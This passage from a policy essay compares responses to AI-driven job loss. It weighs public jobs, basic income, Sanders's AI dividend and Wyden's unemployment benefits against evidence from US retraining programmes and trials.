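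The gains in wellbeing might be smaller too. Susann Fiedler, who co-led the German study, told WU Vienna that just having the option to leave changes how people experience their work. That option would matter less if nobody else were hiring. The trial's participants also received the cash on top of a wage. Someone who had lost a $60,000 salary would replace only a fifth of it with $12,000, and would probably still be unable to pay the rent.

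The trials also do not measure effects on the whole economy. Paying 107 people in a country of more than 80 million does not change rents or wages, and recipients paid no extra tax to fund the payments. Paying every adult would involve large tax rises and a large amount of new spending. In a slump, that spending would help shops stay open, but in cities with too few homes, some of it could go to landlords as higher rents.

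The choice between jobs and basic income would depend heavily on how long the unemployment lasted. Anthropic's economic policy framework (2026) distinguishes a temporary shock from a lasting fall in the demand for human labour. It warns that some measures suited to the first could do harm in the second by tying income more tightly to employment. This is a problem for a jobs programme, because if AI and robots could do nearly all useful work well and cheaply, the government would be paying people for tasks that machines could do better. Cash would then be the more honest response. But that is a long way from today's 4 percent unemployment, and until it happens there will be work for people to do.

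### Sanders's AI dividend

Sen. Bernie Sanders would pay people from a public fund that owns shares in AI companies. His bill would require companies with more than $200 million in yearly receipts from AI services, data centres, computing equipment or advanced robotics to issue new shares to the fund until it owned half of each company. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from his office, estimates that paying out 5 percent of the fund a year would provide more than $1,000 for everyone in America, including children.

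The arithmetic is right, since 5 percent of $7 trillion is $350 billion. But the fund could not sell its shares, so the money would have to come from dividends, according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Other shareholders would own the other half of the companies and receive the same dividends, so the companies would have to pay out $700 billion a year in total, more than the roughly $630 billion that all S&P 500 companies together paid in 2024. OpenAI still makes a loss, and the large, profitable technology companies mostly pay dividends of less than 1 percent of their share price. If the fund earned 1 percent, each person would get about $200.

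Congress would also have to approve the payments and could spend the money on health care, education or housing instead. Sanders's office says that if the companies lost value, they would bear the losses and the federal government would not. The Treasury would lose no money of its own, because it would have paid nothing for the shares. But the fund would lose half of whatever value the companies lost, and the public's dividends would probably shrink.

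The dividend's main attraction is that it would grow if AI companies became very profitable by replacing workers. Casar's tax would grow with the companies' sales, but not with profits that came from lower costs. However, a laid-off translator would get the same $1,000 as the executive who laid her off, so the dividend would do little for her in the year she lost her job.

### Wyden's longer unemployment benefits

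Senator Ron Wyden's proposal is aimed at people who lose their jobs. He released it as draft legislation on 23 October 2026, with three other Democrats as cosponsors. Blake (2026), in *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears*, reports that unemployment benefits could last 52 weeks once unemployment reached 8.5 percent, compared with the current standard maximum of 26 weeks. CBS News' *As AI layoff fears mount, lawmakers weigh a bigger safety net* (2026) describes this as a doubling.

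The draft would also make ordinary benefits more generous. Under the U.S. Senate's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), every state would have to offer at least 26 weeks of benefits and replace at least 75 percent of a worker's earnings, up to a maximum. Each state would set that maximum at no less than two thirds of its average weekly wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

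For example, a designer who earned $60,000 a year would get about $865 a week in a state with an average weekly wage of $1,300:

1. In her best quarter she earned $15,000, and 75 percent of that is $11,250.
2. Divided by 13 weeks, this comes to $865 a week.
3. The state's maximum could be no lower than two thirds of $1,300, or $867, so it would not reduce her benefit.

Under Wyden's plan, she would receive about $22,500 over 26 weeks or $45,000 over 52. A basic income of $1,000 a month would give her $12,000 over a year. Wyden's plan would pay her far more in the first year, when she might still be paying a mortgage based on her old salary.

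Ordinary unemployment insurance leaves out many jobseekers, such as graduates who have never had a job and most self-employed workers. According to the Senate Finance Committee's *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security* (2026), the bill would create a jobseeker's allowance for people who would otherwise get nothing, including gig workers. An earlier version of the bill set the allowance at $250 a week, according to Sen. Bennet's office. If the new allowance matched that, an eligible person would receive $13,000 over a full year, slightly more than the $12,000 from a basic income of $1,000 a month.

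The number of unemployed people would have to rise by roughly 7.5 million to reach the 8.5 percent threshold for a full year of benefits, and AI could seriously damage a few occupations long before then. The designer might also need more than a year to find a new occupation if her old one had disappeared. Monroe (2026), in *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era*, argues that sweeping job losses would require other responses as well. The bill also has little chance of passing soon, because Republicans control the Senate.

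### Speed, reach and targeting

Cash payments usually reach people faster than jobs do. President Trump signed a law providing payments of up to $1,200 per adult on 27 March 2020, and the first deposits arrived in mid-April. People waited longer if the tax authority did not have their bank details. Unemployment insurance is slower to change, and Anthropic notes that many states took months to implement emergency extensions during the pandemic. Casar's first grant-funded crews might start work two years after his bill became law.

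| | Speed | Who benefits | Fit with job loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Casar's jobs | About two years to start | 42,000 workers at current AI sales, plus the people they serve | Moderate, because recipients can hire people who already have jobs |
| Basic income of $1,000 a month | Weeks, once Congress finds the money | Every adult | Poor, because everyone gets the same |
| Sanders's dividend | Depends on the companies' dividends | Everyone, including children | Poor, for the same reason |
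| Wyden's benefits | Weeks for existing claimants, months for new rules | People looking for work | Good, though the longest benefits require high unemployment |

Unemployment insurance therefore looks like the best first response for someone who has just been laid off. It replaces more of her income than a basic income would, and it gives her time to find a job that suits her. Public jobs would be more useful for people still out of work months later, and reserving the jobs for them would also fit a small budget.

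Anthropic has proposed a way to link job creation and basic income. When unemployment reached about 10 percent, the government would make monthly payments to people who had used up their unemployment benefits or could not find a first job. It would pay more to those who took jobs in fields short of workers, such as child care, elder care and infrastructure. Anthropic has an interest in this debate because it would have to pay Casar's tax, but the idea is sensible because it would support people who could not work and reward those who did work the country needed. Someone would still have to create and supervise those jobs, so the plan would need an organisation much like the Work Protection Administration.

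### Polls on work and cash

In a poll of more than 3,000 Americans on how society should respond to job loss from AI, respondents preferred earning support through national service to receiving direct financial support by 7 to 1. Only one in ten supported anything resembling a basic income. Jason Mangone and Vicky Hausman describe the results in *AI is eliminating the bottom rung. National service can replace it* (Washington Examiner, 2026).

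Mangone runs More in Common US and Hausman runs the American Service Project, the two organisations that conducted the poll, and their article argues for national service. The article does not quote the full question, so it is hard to tell how much the wording influenced the answers, but "earning" support sounds more admirable than "receiving" it. National service for young people also differs from a permanent job for a 50-year-old accountant. The poll is probably right about the direction of public opinion, but the 7 to 1 ratio is less reliable.

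Other polls have found much more support for basic income when they did not offer work as an alternative. In a 2018 poll by Gallup and Northeastern University, 48 percent supported a basic income as a way to help Americans who lost their jobs to AI. In a 2020 Pew Research Center poll, 45 percent favoured giving all adult citizens $1,000 a month, whether or not they worked. In the latest AP-NORC poll, cited by Blake, nearly 80 percent called protecting workers in the age of AI extremely or very important, but people who gave that answer could favour either job creation or basic income.

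None of these questions included other uses for the same money. A more useful poll would ask whether the government should spend $75,000 on one job that pays $50,000 or give $12,000 each to six unemployed people.

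## Job creation compared with retraining

Retraining costs a small fraction of what a public job costs, but it raises total employment only where employers have jobs they cannot fill. The best American trial of federally funded training found no gain in earnings, though the test was too weak to be conclusive. Training that employers help to run has a better record. Casar's bill would pay for both public jobs and training, and up to a fifth of the trust fund could go to training.

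### Too few skills or too few jobs

Suppose a town has 100 unemployed people and 100 vacancies, many for hospital technicians and truck drivers. Only 60 of the people can do any of the jobs. They find work, and the other 40 stay unemployed while 40 jobs stay empty. If those 40 people learn the missing skills, everyone can work.

Now suppose the town has only 40 vacancies. Employers fill them all from the 60 people who already qualify. Training the rest gives employers more applicants to choose from, but 60 people will still be out of work.

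| | 100 vacancies | 40 vacancies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People out of work at the start | 100 | 100 |
| In work with no programme | 60 | 40 |
| In work if the unqualified 40 retrain | 100 | 40 |
| In work if the government adds 40 public jobs | 100 | 80 |

The 40 public jobs would cost $3 million a year at $75,000 each, while training 40 people would cost about $160,000 at recent federal prices. Training is the better buy in the first town, where it also fills the private vacancies, but it adds no jobs in the second town.

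In practice, the number of vacancies is less fixed than this. A firm that finds more skilled applicants may expand, though probably not in the middle of a slump. Training can also change who gets the scarce jobs without adding to the total. For example, it can help someone who has been out of work for two years compete with someone laid off last week, which may be fairer.

The United States has resembled both towns since 2009. In late 2009 it had more than six unemployed people for every vacancy, and in 2022 it had nearly two vacancies for every unemployed person. With unemployment at 4 percent, most places are now closer to the first town than the second.

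Casar has the second town in mind when he compares training to giving "swimming lessons to passengers of the Titanic". The ship had lifeboat places for only about half the people aboard, and swimming lessons would not have added any. The comparison holds if AI eliminates jobs across the economy faster than new ones appear.

The lifeboat comparison works less well in ordinary times, because the number of lifeboat places was fixed, while jobs keep opening up. Even in 2009, US employers made more than 40 million hires. The comparison also fails if AI shrinks some occupations while others are short of workers, which is when new skills are most useful. But Casar objects only to funding training alone during mass unemployment, and he says the response should include retraining.

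### The national trial of federal training

The strongest test of federal training is a randomised trial that the Labor Department commissioned in 2008. Mathematica's *Providing Public Workforce Services to Job Seekers* gives the results for 28 randomly selected areas, where more than 35,000 people enrolled, nearly all between late 2011 and early 2013. Unemployment was then between 7 and 9 percent. Staff at public job centres assigned people at random to one of three groups:

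- The first group could use everything the centre offered, including money for training.
- The second could get one-to-one help from staff, such as career advice and skills assessments, but no training money for 15 months.
- The third could use only basic services, such as job listings and computers.

Over 30 months, people in the first two groups who could get training money were no more likely to have a job, and earned no more, than those who could not. Those who could get it seemed to earn slightly less early on, probably because some were in class instead of at work. Of those who trained for a particular occupation, only 41 percent found a job in it.

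The trial was a weak test of training itself, because many people in the second group found other ways to pay for a course. Half of the first group trained, compared with 41 percent of the second. If training had raised pay by $5,000 a year for each additional trainee, the first group's average pay would have risen by only $450 a year, which is easy to miss.

The estimates are too noisy to show that training does harm, either. In the survey data, the first group earned about $3,750 less than the second over the 30 months. If that loss had fallen only on the extra 9 percent who trained, each would have lost nearly $42,000, which is not believable because the average person in the second group earned about that much in the whole period. Fortson, Rotz and colleagues (2017), in *National Experimental Evaluation of Adult and Dislocated Worker Programs*, call the evidence on training "inconclusive"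 but say it suggests that training was not effective. I would put more weight on their finding that the evidence is inconclusive.

Mathematica calculated that training would eventually benefit society overall if it raised average earnings in the first group by $52 a quarter from the end of the study until retirement. By the last year, that group was earning $105 to $199 more a quarter according to official employment records, but less according to the survey.

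One-to-one help did much better. In the survey, people who could get it earned $7,100 (20 percent) more over 30 months than people limited to basic services. Official records show a smaller gain of $3,300 over three years. The larger figure is hard to believe, because people who could get one-to-one help received only 27 more minutes of it on average, and household incomes in the two groups were about the same. But the additional services cost less than $900 per person, so even the smaller gain would easily justify them.

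### Studies of workers exposed to AI

Hyman, Lahey and colleagues (2025) found a more hopeful result in *How Retrainable Are AI-Exposed Workers?*. They matched about 108,000 people who received federally funded training between 2012 and 2023 with similar people who received only job-search help. Among workers from occupations that AI could heavily affect, trainees earned about $1,470, or 14 percent, more per quarter after the programme. The most common of these occupations included customer service representative, cashier and office clerk.

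The trainees who gained most tended to move into work less exposed to AI. People who trained for occupations that AI could affect heavily gained about $1,040 a quarter, 29 percent less than exposed trainees as a whole. In a revised version of the study, Hyman and colleagues found that the gain for exposed workers rose from about $1,000 a quarter before 2020 to $3,000 in 2022–2024, mainly because people moved into less exposed work.

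These estimated gains are probably too high. People were not assigned to training at random, and those who persuaded a caseworker to fund a course may have been more determined than people of the same age, schooling and former job who did not. The main sample also includes only people with earnings in every quarter observed, which leaves out those who trained and found no work, although including them hardly changed the result. The study follows earnings for only three quarters after the programme.

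The gains from training were largest when employers were badly short of staff. Hyman and colleagues suggest that a certificate counts for more when firms have to consider people they would normally reject. If so, training would work worst during mass unemployment, which matters for Casar's argument. Card and colleagues' worldwide review suggested the opposite, but largely because of German data. Hyman and colleagues' American study therefore seems a better guide to Casar's bill, though neither study covers a slump caused by AI.

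Jacobs and Canedy (2026) are more pessimistic in *Did US Worker Retraining Reduce Participant Automation Exposure?*, which analysed 23 million records from the same federal system. About 5 percent of participants received any formal training, while the rest got lighter help such as job matching and career advice. Jacobs and Canedy scored each participant on the change in their pay and in how routine their work was, since software and machines have mostly replaced routine tasks so far. By that measure, 61 percent of people who trained ended up better off, compared with 58 percent of those who did not.

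Most of the improvement came from pay. About three quarters of trainees earned more in real terms than before, but only 39 percent moved to work with fewer routine mental tasks. The courses may have caused little of the increase in pay. Trainees had been earning about half as much as other participants, often after a difficult period, and some of their pay would have recovered anyway.

Jacobs and Canedy had enough information on occupations for only about 1 percent of the records, and those records may come from better-run areas. Their measure of routine work is also a poor guide to which jobs AI could automate, because AI can do plenty of work that isn't routine. A cashier who retrained as a bookkeeper, for example, might have left a job exposed to one kind of automation for a job exposed to another.

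The two studies also seem to disagree about recent years. Hyman and colleagues found the largest gains after 2021, but Jacobs and Canedy found that the share of participants who ended up better off fell from 65 percent in 2020 to 48 percent in 2023. Both could be right, because Hyman and colleagues compared trainees with similar people who had not trained, while Jacobs and Canedy compared each person's pay before and after the programme. If real wages fell for nearly everyone, trainees could earn less in real terms than before and still earn more than similar people who had not trained.

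### Training after trade layoffs and for particular industries

Trade Adjustment Assistance is the closest American precedent for retraining people whose occupations have permanently declined. It paid for longer courses and extended income support for workers who lost their jobs to foreign competition. It stopped accepting new groups of workers when Congress let it lapse in 2022.

An early government-funded evaluation found that participants earned less over the first few years than similar people claiming unemployment benefits. Benjamin Hyman's *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?* (2018) followed people for longer, used a better comparison and found a more favourable result. Workers' applications went to investigators more or less by chance, and some investigators approved more cases than others, so Hyman could compare people who got help because they drew a lenient investigator with similar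 people who drew a strict one. Those who got help lost income while they trained and then earned more than the others, though their lead eventually faded.

AI could differ from imports because it might also threaten the jobs workers retrain for within a few years. A former textile worker who trained as a medical assistant did not have to worry that imports would take that job too.

The programme also offered wage insurance to workers aged 50 and over. If they took a lower-paid job, the government temporarily made up part of the difference. Jacobs and Canedy cite recent evidence that this helped people return to work sooner and earn more in the long run. Wage insurance might suit a 58-year-old clerk better than a training course would.

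The most convincing evidence for training comes from programmes aimed at particular industries. Lawrence Katz, Jonathan Roth, Richard Hendra and Kelsey Schaberg reviewed randomised trials of these programmes in *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022). The programmes typically screened applicants, taught skills that local employers said they needed, and helped people find jobs and deal with problems such as transport. Participants earned substantially more than applicants who were randomly denied a place, and the gains often lasted for years. The gains came mainly from better-paid jobs rather than higher employment.

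A programme that screens for applicants likely to finish the course and impress an employer will get more from its money, but it will turn away many of the people who most need help. Most participants were also low-wage workers moving into better jobs, rather than professionals trying to avoid worse ones. Some trained for entry-level jobs in information technology, where AI may since have reduced the demand for beginners. Expanding these programmes quickly would also require many more good providers than there are now.

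Jacobs and Canedy's records fit the same pattern. They show that 71 percent of people in registered apprenticeships or courses customised for an employer ended up better off. Some would have done well anyway, because an employer had already chosen them. But a course with a job at the end avoids the most common failure in the national trial, where people trained for an occupation and then did not find work in it. In 2023–24, apprenticeships made up just 2 percent of federally funded training under this system.

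### Whether a clerk or programmer would change occupation

A laid-off office worker might be able to do a construction or care job but not be willing to take one. Median pay in 2024 was about $44,000 for general office clerks and $133,000 for software developers, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. The table compares these figures with typical full-time pay in jobs the bill might fund.

| New job | Pay | Change for the clerk | Change for the developer |
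| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Home care aide | $34,900 | 21 percent less | 74 percent less |
| Construction labourer | $47,400 | 8 percent more | 64 percent less |
| Grant-funded job at $50,000 | $50,000 | 14 percent more | 62 percent less |
| Qualified electrician | $61,800 | 40 percent more | 54 percent less |

Few developers would accept any of these jobs while they had savings and a chance of finding something closer to their old work. The clerk would lose less by taking one, and could gain from a construction job. But most clerks are women and many are over 50, and construction sites employ few people from either group.

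The clerk would need years to reach an electrician's pay because the apprenticeship is long. If she later moved to another state, she might need a new licence. Home care has few such barriers, which is one reason it pays so little.

A long course is harder to justify for older workers. If a clerk gives up $44,000 in wages to train for a year and then earns $5,000 a year more, she needs almost nine years to recover the loss, and a 60-year-old would probably retire first. In Jacobs and Canedy's data, 65 percent of participants in their early twenties ended up better off, compared with 47 percent of those in their early sixties. A long course is easier to justify when nobody is hiring, because the trainee then gives up little in wages.

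Retraining also doesn't bring jobs closer to the people who need them. If the vacancies are in Houston and a clerk lives in Atlanta, where her husband works and her mother needs care, she may finish a course and still be unemployed. Jacobs and Canedy found that the best predictors of success were people's previous occupation and industry, followed by the local agency that served them. Grants can fund jobs where unemployed people already live, if organisations there apply.

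Many displaced people change occupation. Only 27 percent of the participants in Jacobs and Canedy's study returned to the same occupation, and 45 percent to the same industry. Some of the changes were small, since a cashier who becomes a customer service representative counts as having switched. But among people who received training, the share working in hospitals, clinics and residential care rose from about 14 to 23 percent. Another 16 percent became lorry drivers, which looks risky because several companies are trying to build driverless lorries.

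They were mostly low-paid workers, so their willingness to switch is weak evidence about developers. Better-paid people may need less help, though. Manning and Aguirre, in *How Adaptable Are American Workers to AI-Induced Job Displacement?*, rated occupations by how well their workers could cope with losing a job. Of the 37.1 million workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, 26.5 million were in occupations that scored above the median. Another 6.1 million were much less able to cope, and Route Fifty's *Most workers at risk from AI can transition, report finds* (2026) says they are mainly in clerical and administrative jobs.

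The ratings describe whole occupations, so they will be wrong about many individuals. They also don't measure how people would cope if millions of others were looking for work at the same time. A developer with savings can normally wait for a good offer, but her savings will run out if employers have stopped hiring.

The bill's other fields offer displaced office workers closer matches than roofing or home care. A developer could maintain a school district's software, and a clerk could run the front desk at a clinic. But AI can already do part of these jobs and may soon do more, so the Work Protection Administration would often have to choose between jobs that suit these workers and jobs that are likely to last.

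### How many people the bill could train

According to PRIA, the bill's training money would go to programmes under the Workforce Innovation and Opportunity Act, the main federal training law. Funding could start in fiscal year 2027, but the trust fund would probably still be empty then. Training could get at most a fifth of the fund, and its actual share might be much smaller.

If the AI tax raised $3 billion, training could get up to $600 million. The Congressional Research Service's *State Service Data for the Adult Activities Program* (2025) puts average federal spending on training at about $2,400 per trainee in the year to June 2024. Advice and other career services cost about another $1,600 per participant, and almost everyone in the programme receives them, so $4,000 is a more realistic cost per trainee.

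Even that leaves out what trainees and other public programmes pay. In the national trial, training cost an average of $3,223 for each person in the group with full access. Half of them trained, so the cost was about $6,400 per trainee, or roughly $9,000 at today's prices. The table shows how many people $600 million would cover at each price, with public jobs for comparison.

| What the money pays for | Cost per person | People covered |
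| --- | --- | --- |
| The usual federal share of training | $2,400 | 250,000 |
| The same, plus career services | $4,000 | 150,000 |
| The full cost of training | $9,000 | 67,000 |
| A public job for one year | $75,000 | 8,000 |

At current AI sales, the training share would be nearly $790 million, enough to train about 200,000 people at $4,000 each. The federal programme for adults trained about 120,000 people in the year to June 2024 on a total budget of $881 million. It trained slightly fewer the following year, according to the Department of Labor's *WIOA Titles I and III National Performance Summary*. Casar's bill could therefore more than double the number of people trained, as long as Congress did not cut the existing budget in response.

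Training money could reach people quickly because local job centres already exist. But their spending per trainee varies widely, with Florida spending $208 and Kansas $8,878, and a few hundred dollars is not enough to retrain a clerk as an electrician. Jacobs and Canedy also note that trainees must choose among more than 75,000 courses without comparable information on how well each one works.

The Work Protection Administration could get more from the training money by spending it on people in the jobs it funds. For example, a grant could pay the wages of apprentices on a home-repair crew while the training share paid for their classes. The apprentices would still need an employer after the grant ended.

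### Bills that put training first

The other bills in Congress would spend less on workers, and some would spend nothing on retraining at first. The bipartisan AI Workforce PREPARE Act would mainly gather information. According to Fortune (2026), it would improve the Bureau of Labor Statistics' forecasts for occupations that automation could affect, as well as the tracking of AI layoffs. It would study rapid retraining but not fund it. The bill is compatible with Casar's, and its forecasts would help people choose a training course, but it would offer nothing to someone who lost her job next spring.

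Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler propose a tax credit for training people who still have jobs. Under the *AI Workforce Training Act* (2026), a company could claim back 30 percent of what it spent on training staff in AI, up to $2,500 per employee each year. Fortune reports that the training could cover machine learning, prompt writing and AI ethics. In Fox Business' *Bipartisan bill looks to prepare workforce for AI future*, Lawler says the credit would prepare people for "the high-paying tech jobs of tomorrow".

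Employers choose the training, which is promising because employer-led courses have a good record. But many firms would have trained their staff anyway. If a company was already planning a $2,000 course, the Treasury would give it $600 and nobody would learn anything extra. The credit also favours the kind of training that brought jobseekers smaller gains in Hyman and colleagues' study, though existing staff may benefit more because they can use the skills immediately. A firm whose staff become much faster with AI may also decide it needs fewer of them.

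Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act of 2026* would create a national board to support training and education for workers as employers adopt AI. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, has a bill called the Make AI Work for Americans Act. In his 2025 roadmap *AI for America*, Kelly proposed that AI companies pay into a fund for retraining and apprenticeships, among other things. His proposal would raise money in a similar way to Casar's bill but spend it mainly on training rather than public jobs.

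### The case for training

The $75,000 that one public job costs for a year could instead train almost 19 people at $4,000 each. If each of them then earned $2,000 more a year, about a third of the gain that Hyman and colleagues first estimated for exposed workers, their combined gain would be about $37,500 a year. That would equal the cost of the courses after two years, not counting any wages lost during training. The public job would pay one person $50,000 and repair some roofs, but continuing it for another year would cost the government another $75,000.

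If the true gain were zero, as the national trial may suggest, the government would have spent the $75,000 for nothing, and 19 people would have lost several months each. Paying for a public job is safer in that sense, because at least one person certainly gets paid and some work gets done.

Training also leads to private jobs, which need no further subsidy and can last for decades. It avoids the risk that a city will spend a grant on workers it would have hired anyway. It also suits mild disruption. If AI temporarily put 850,000 more people out of work, as Goldman Sachs forecasts, the bill's training funds could cover nearly a quarter of them at current AI sales, while the jobs it funds would employ only one in twenty. Many of the rest would find work without training or a subsidized job.

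The case for retraining is weakest in its reliance on guesses about which occupations will still need people. In the 2010s, politicians and companies urged workers in declining industries to learn to code, and programming is now among the occupations most exposed to AI. Course providers could make the same mistake with bookkeeping or lorry driving. Short courses tied to a vacancy limit the damage, because the employer has already decided to hire and the trainee loses months rather than years if the job later disappears.
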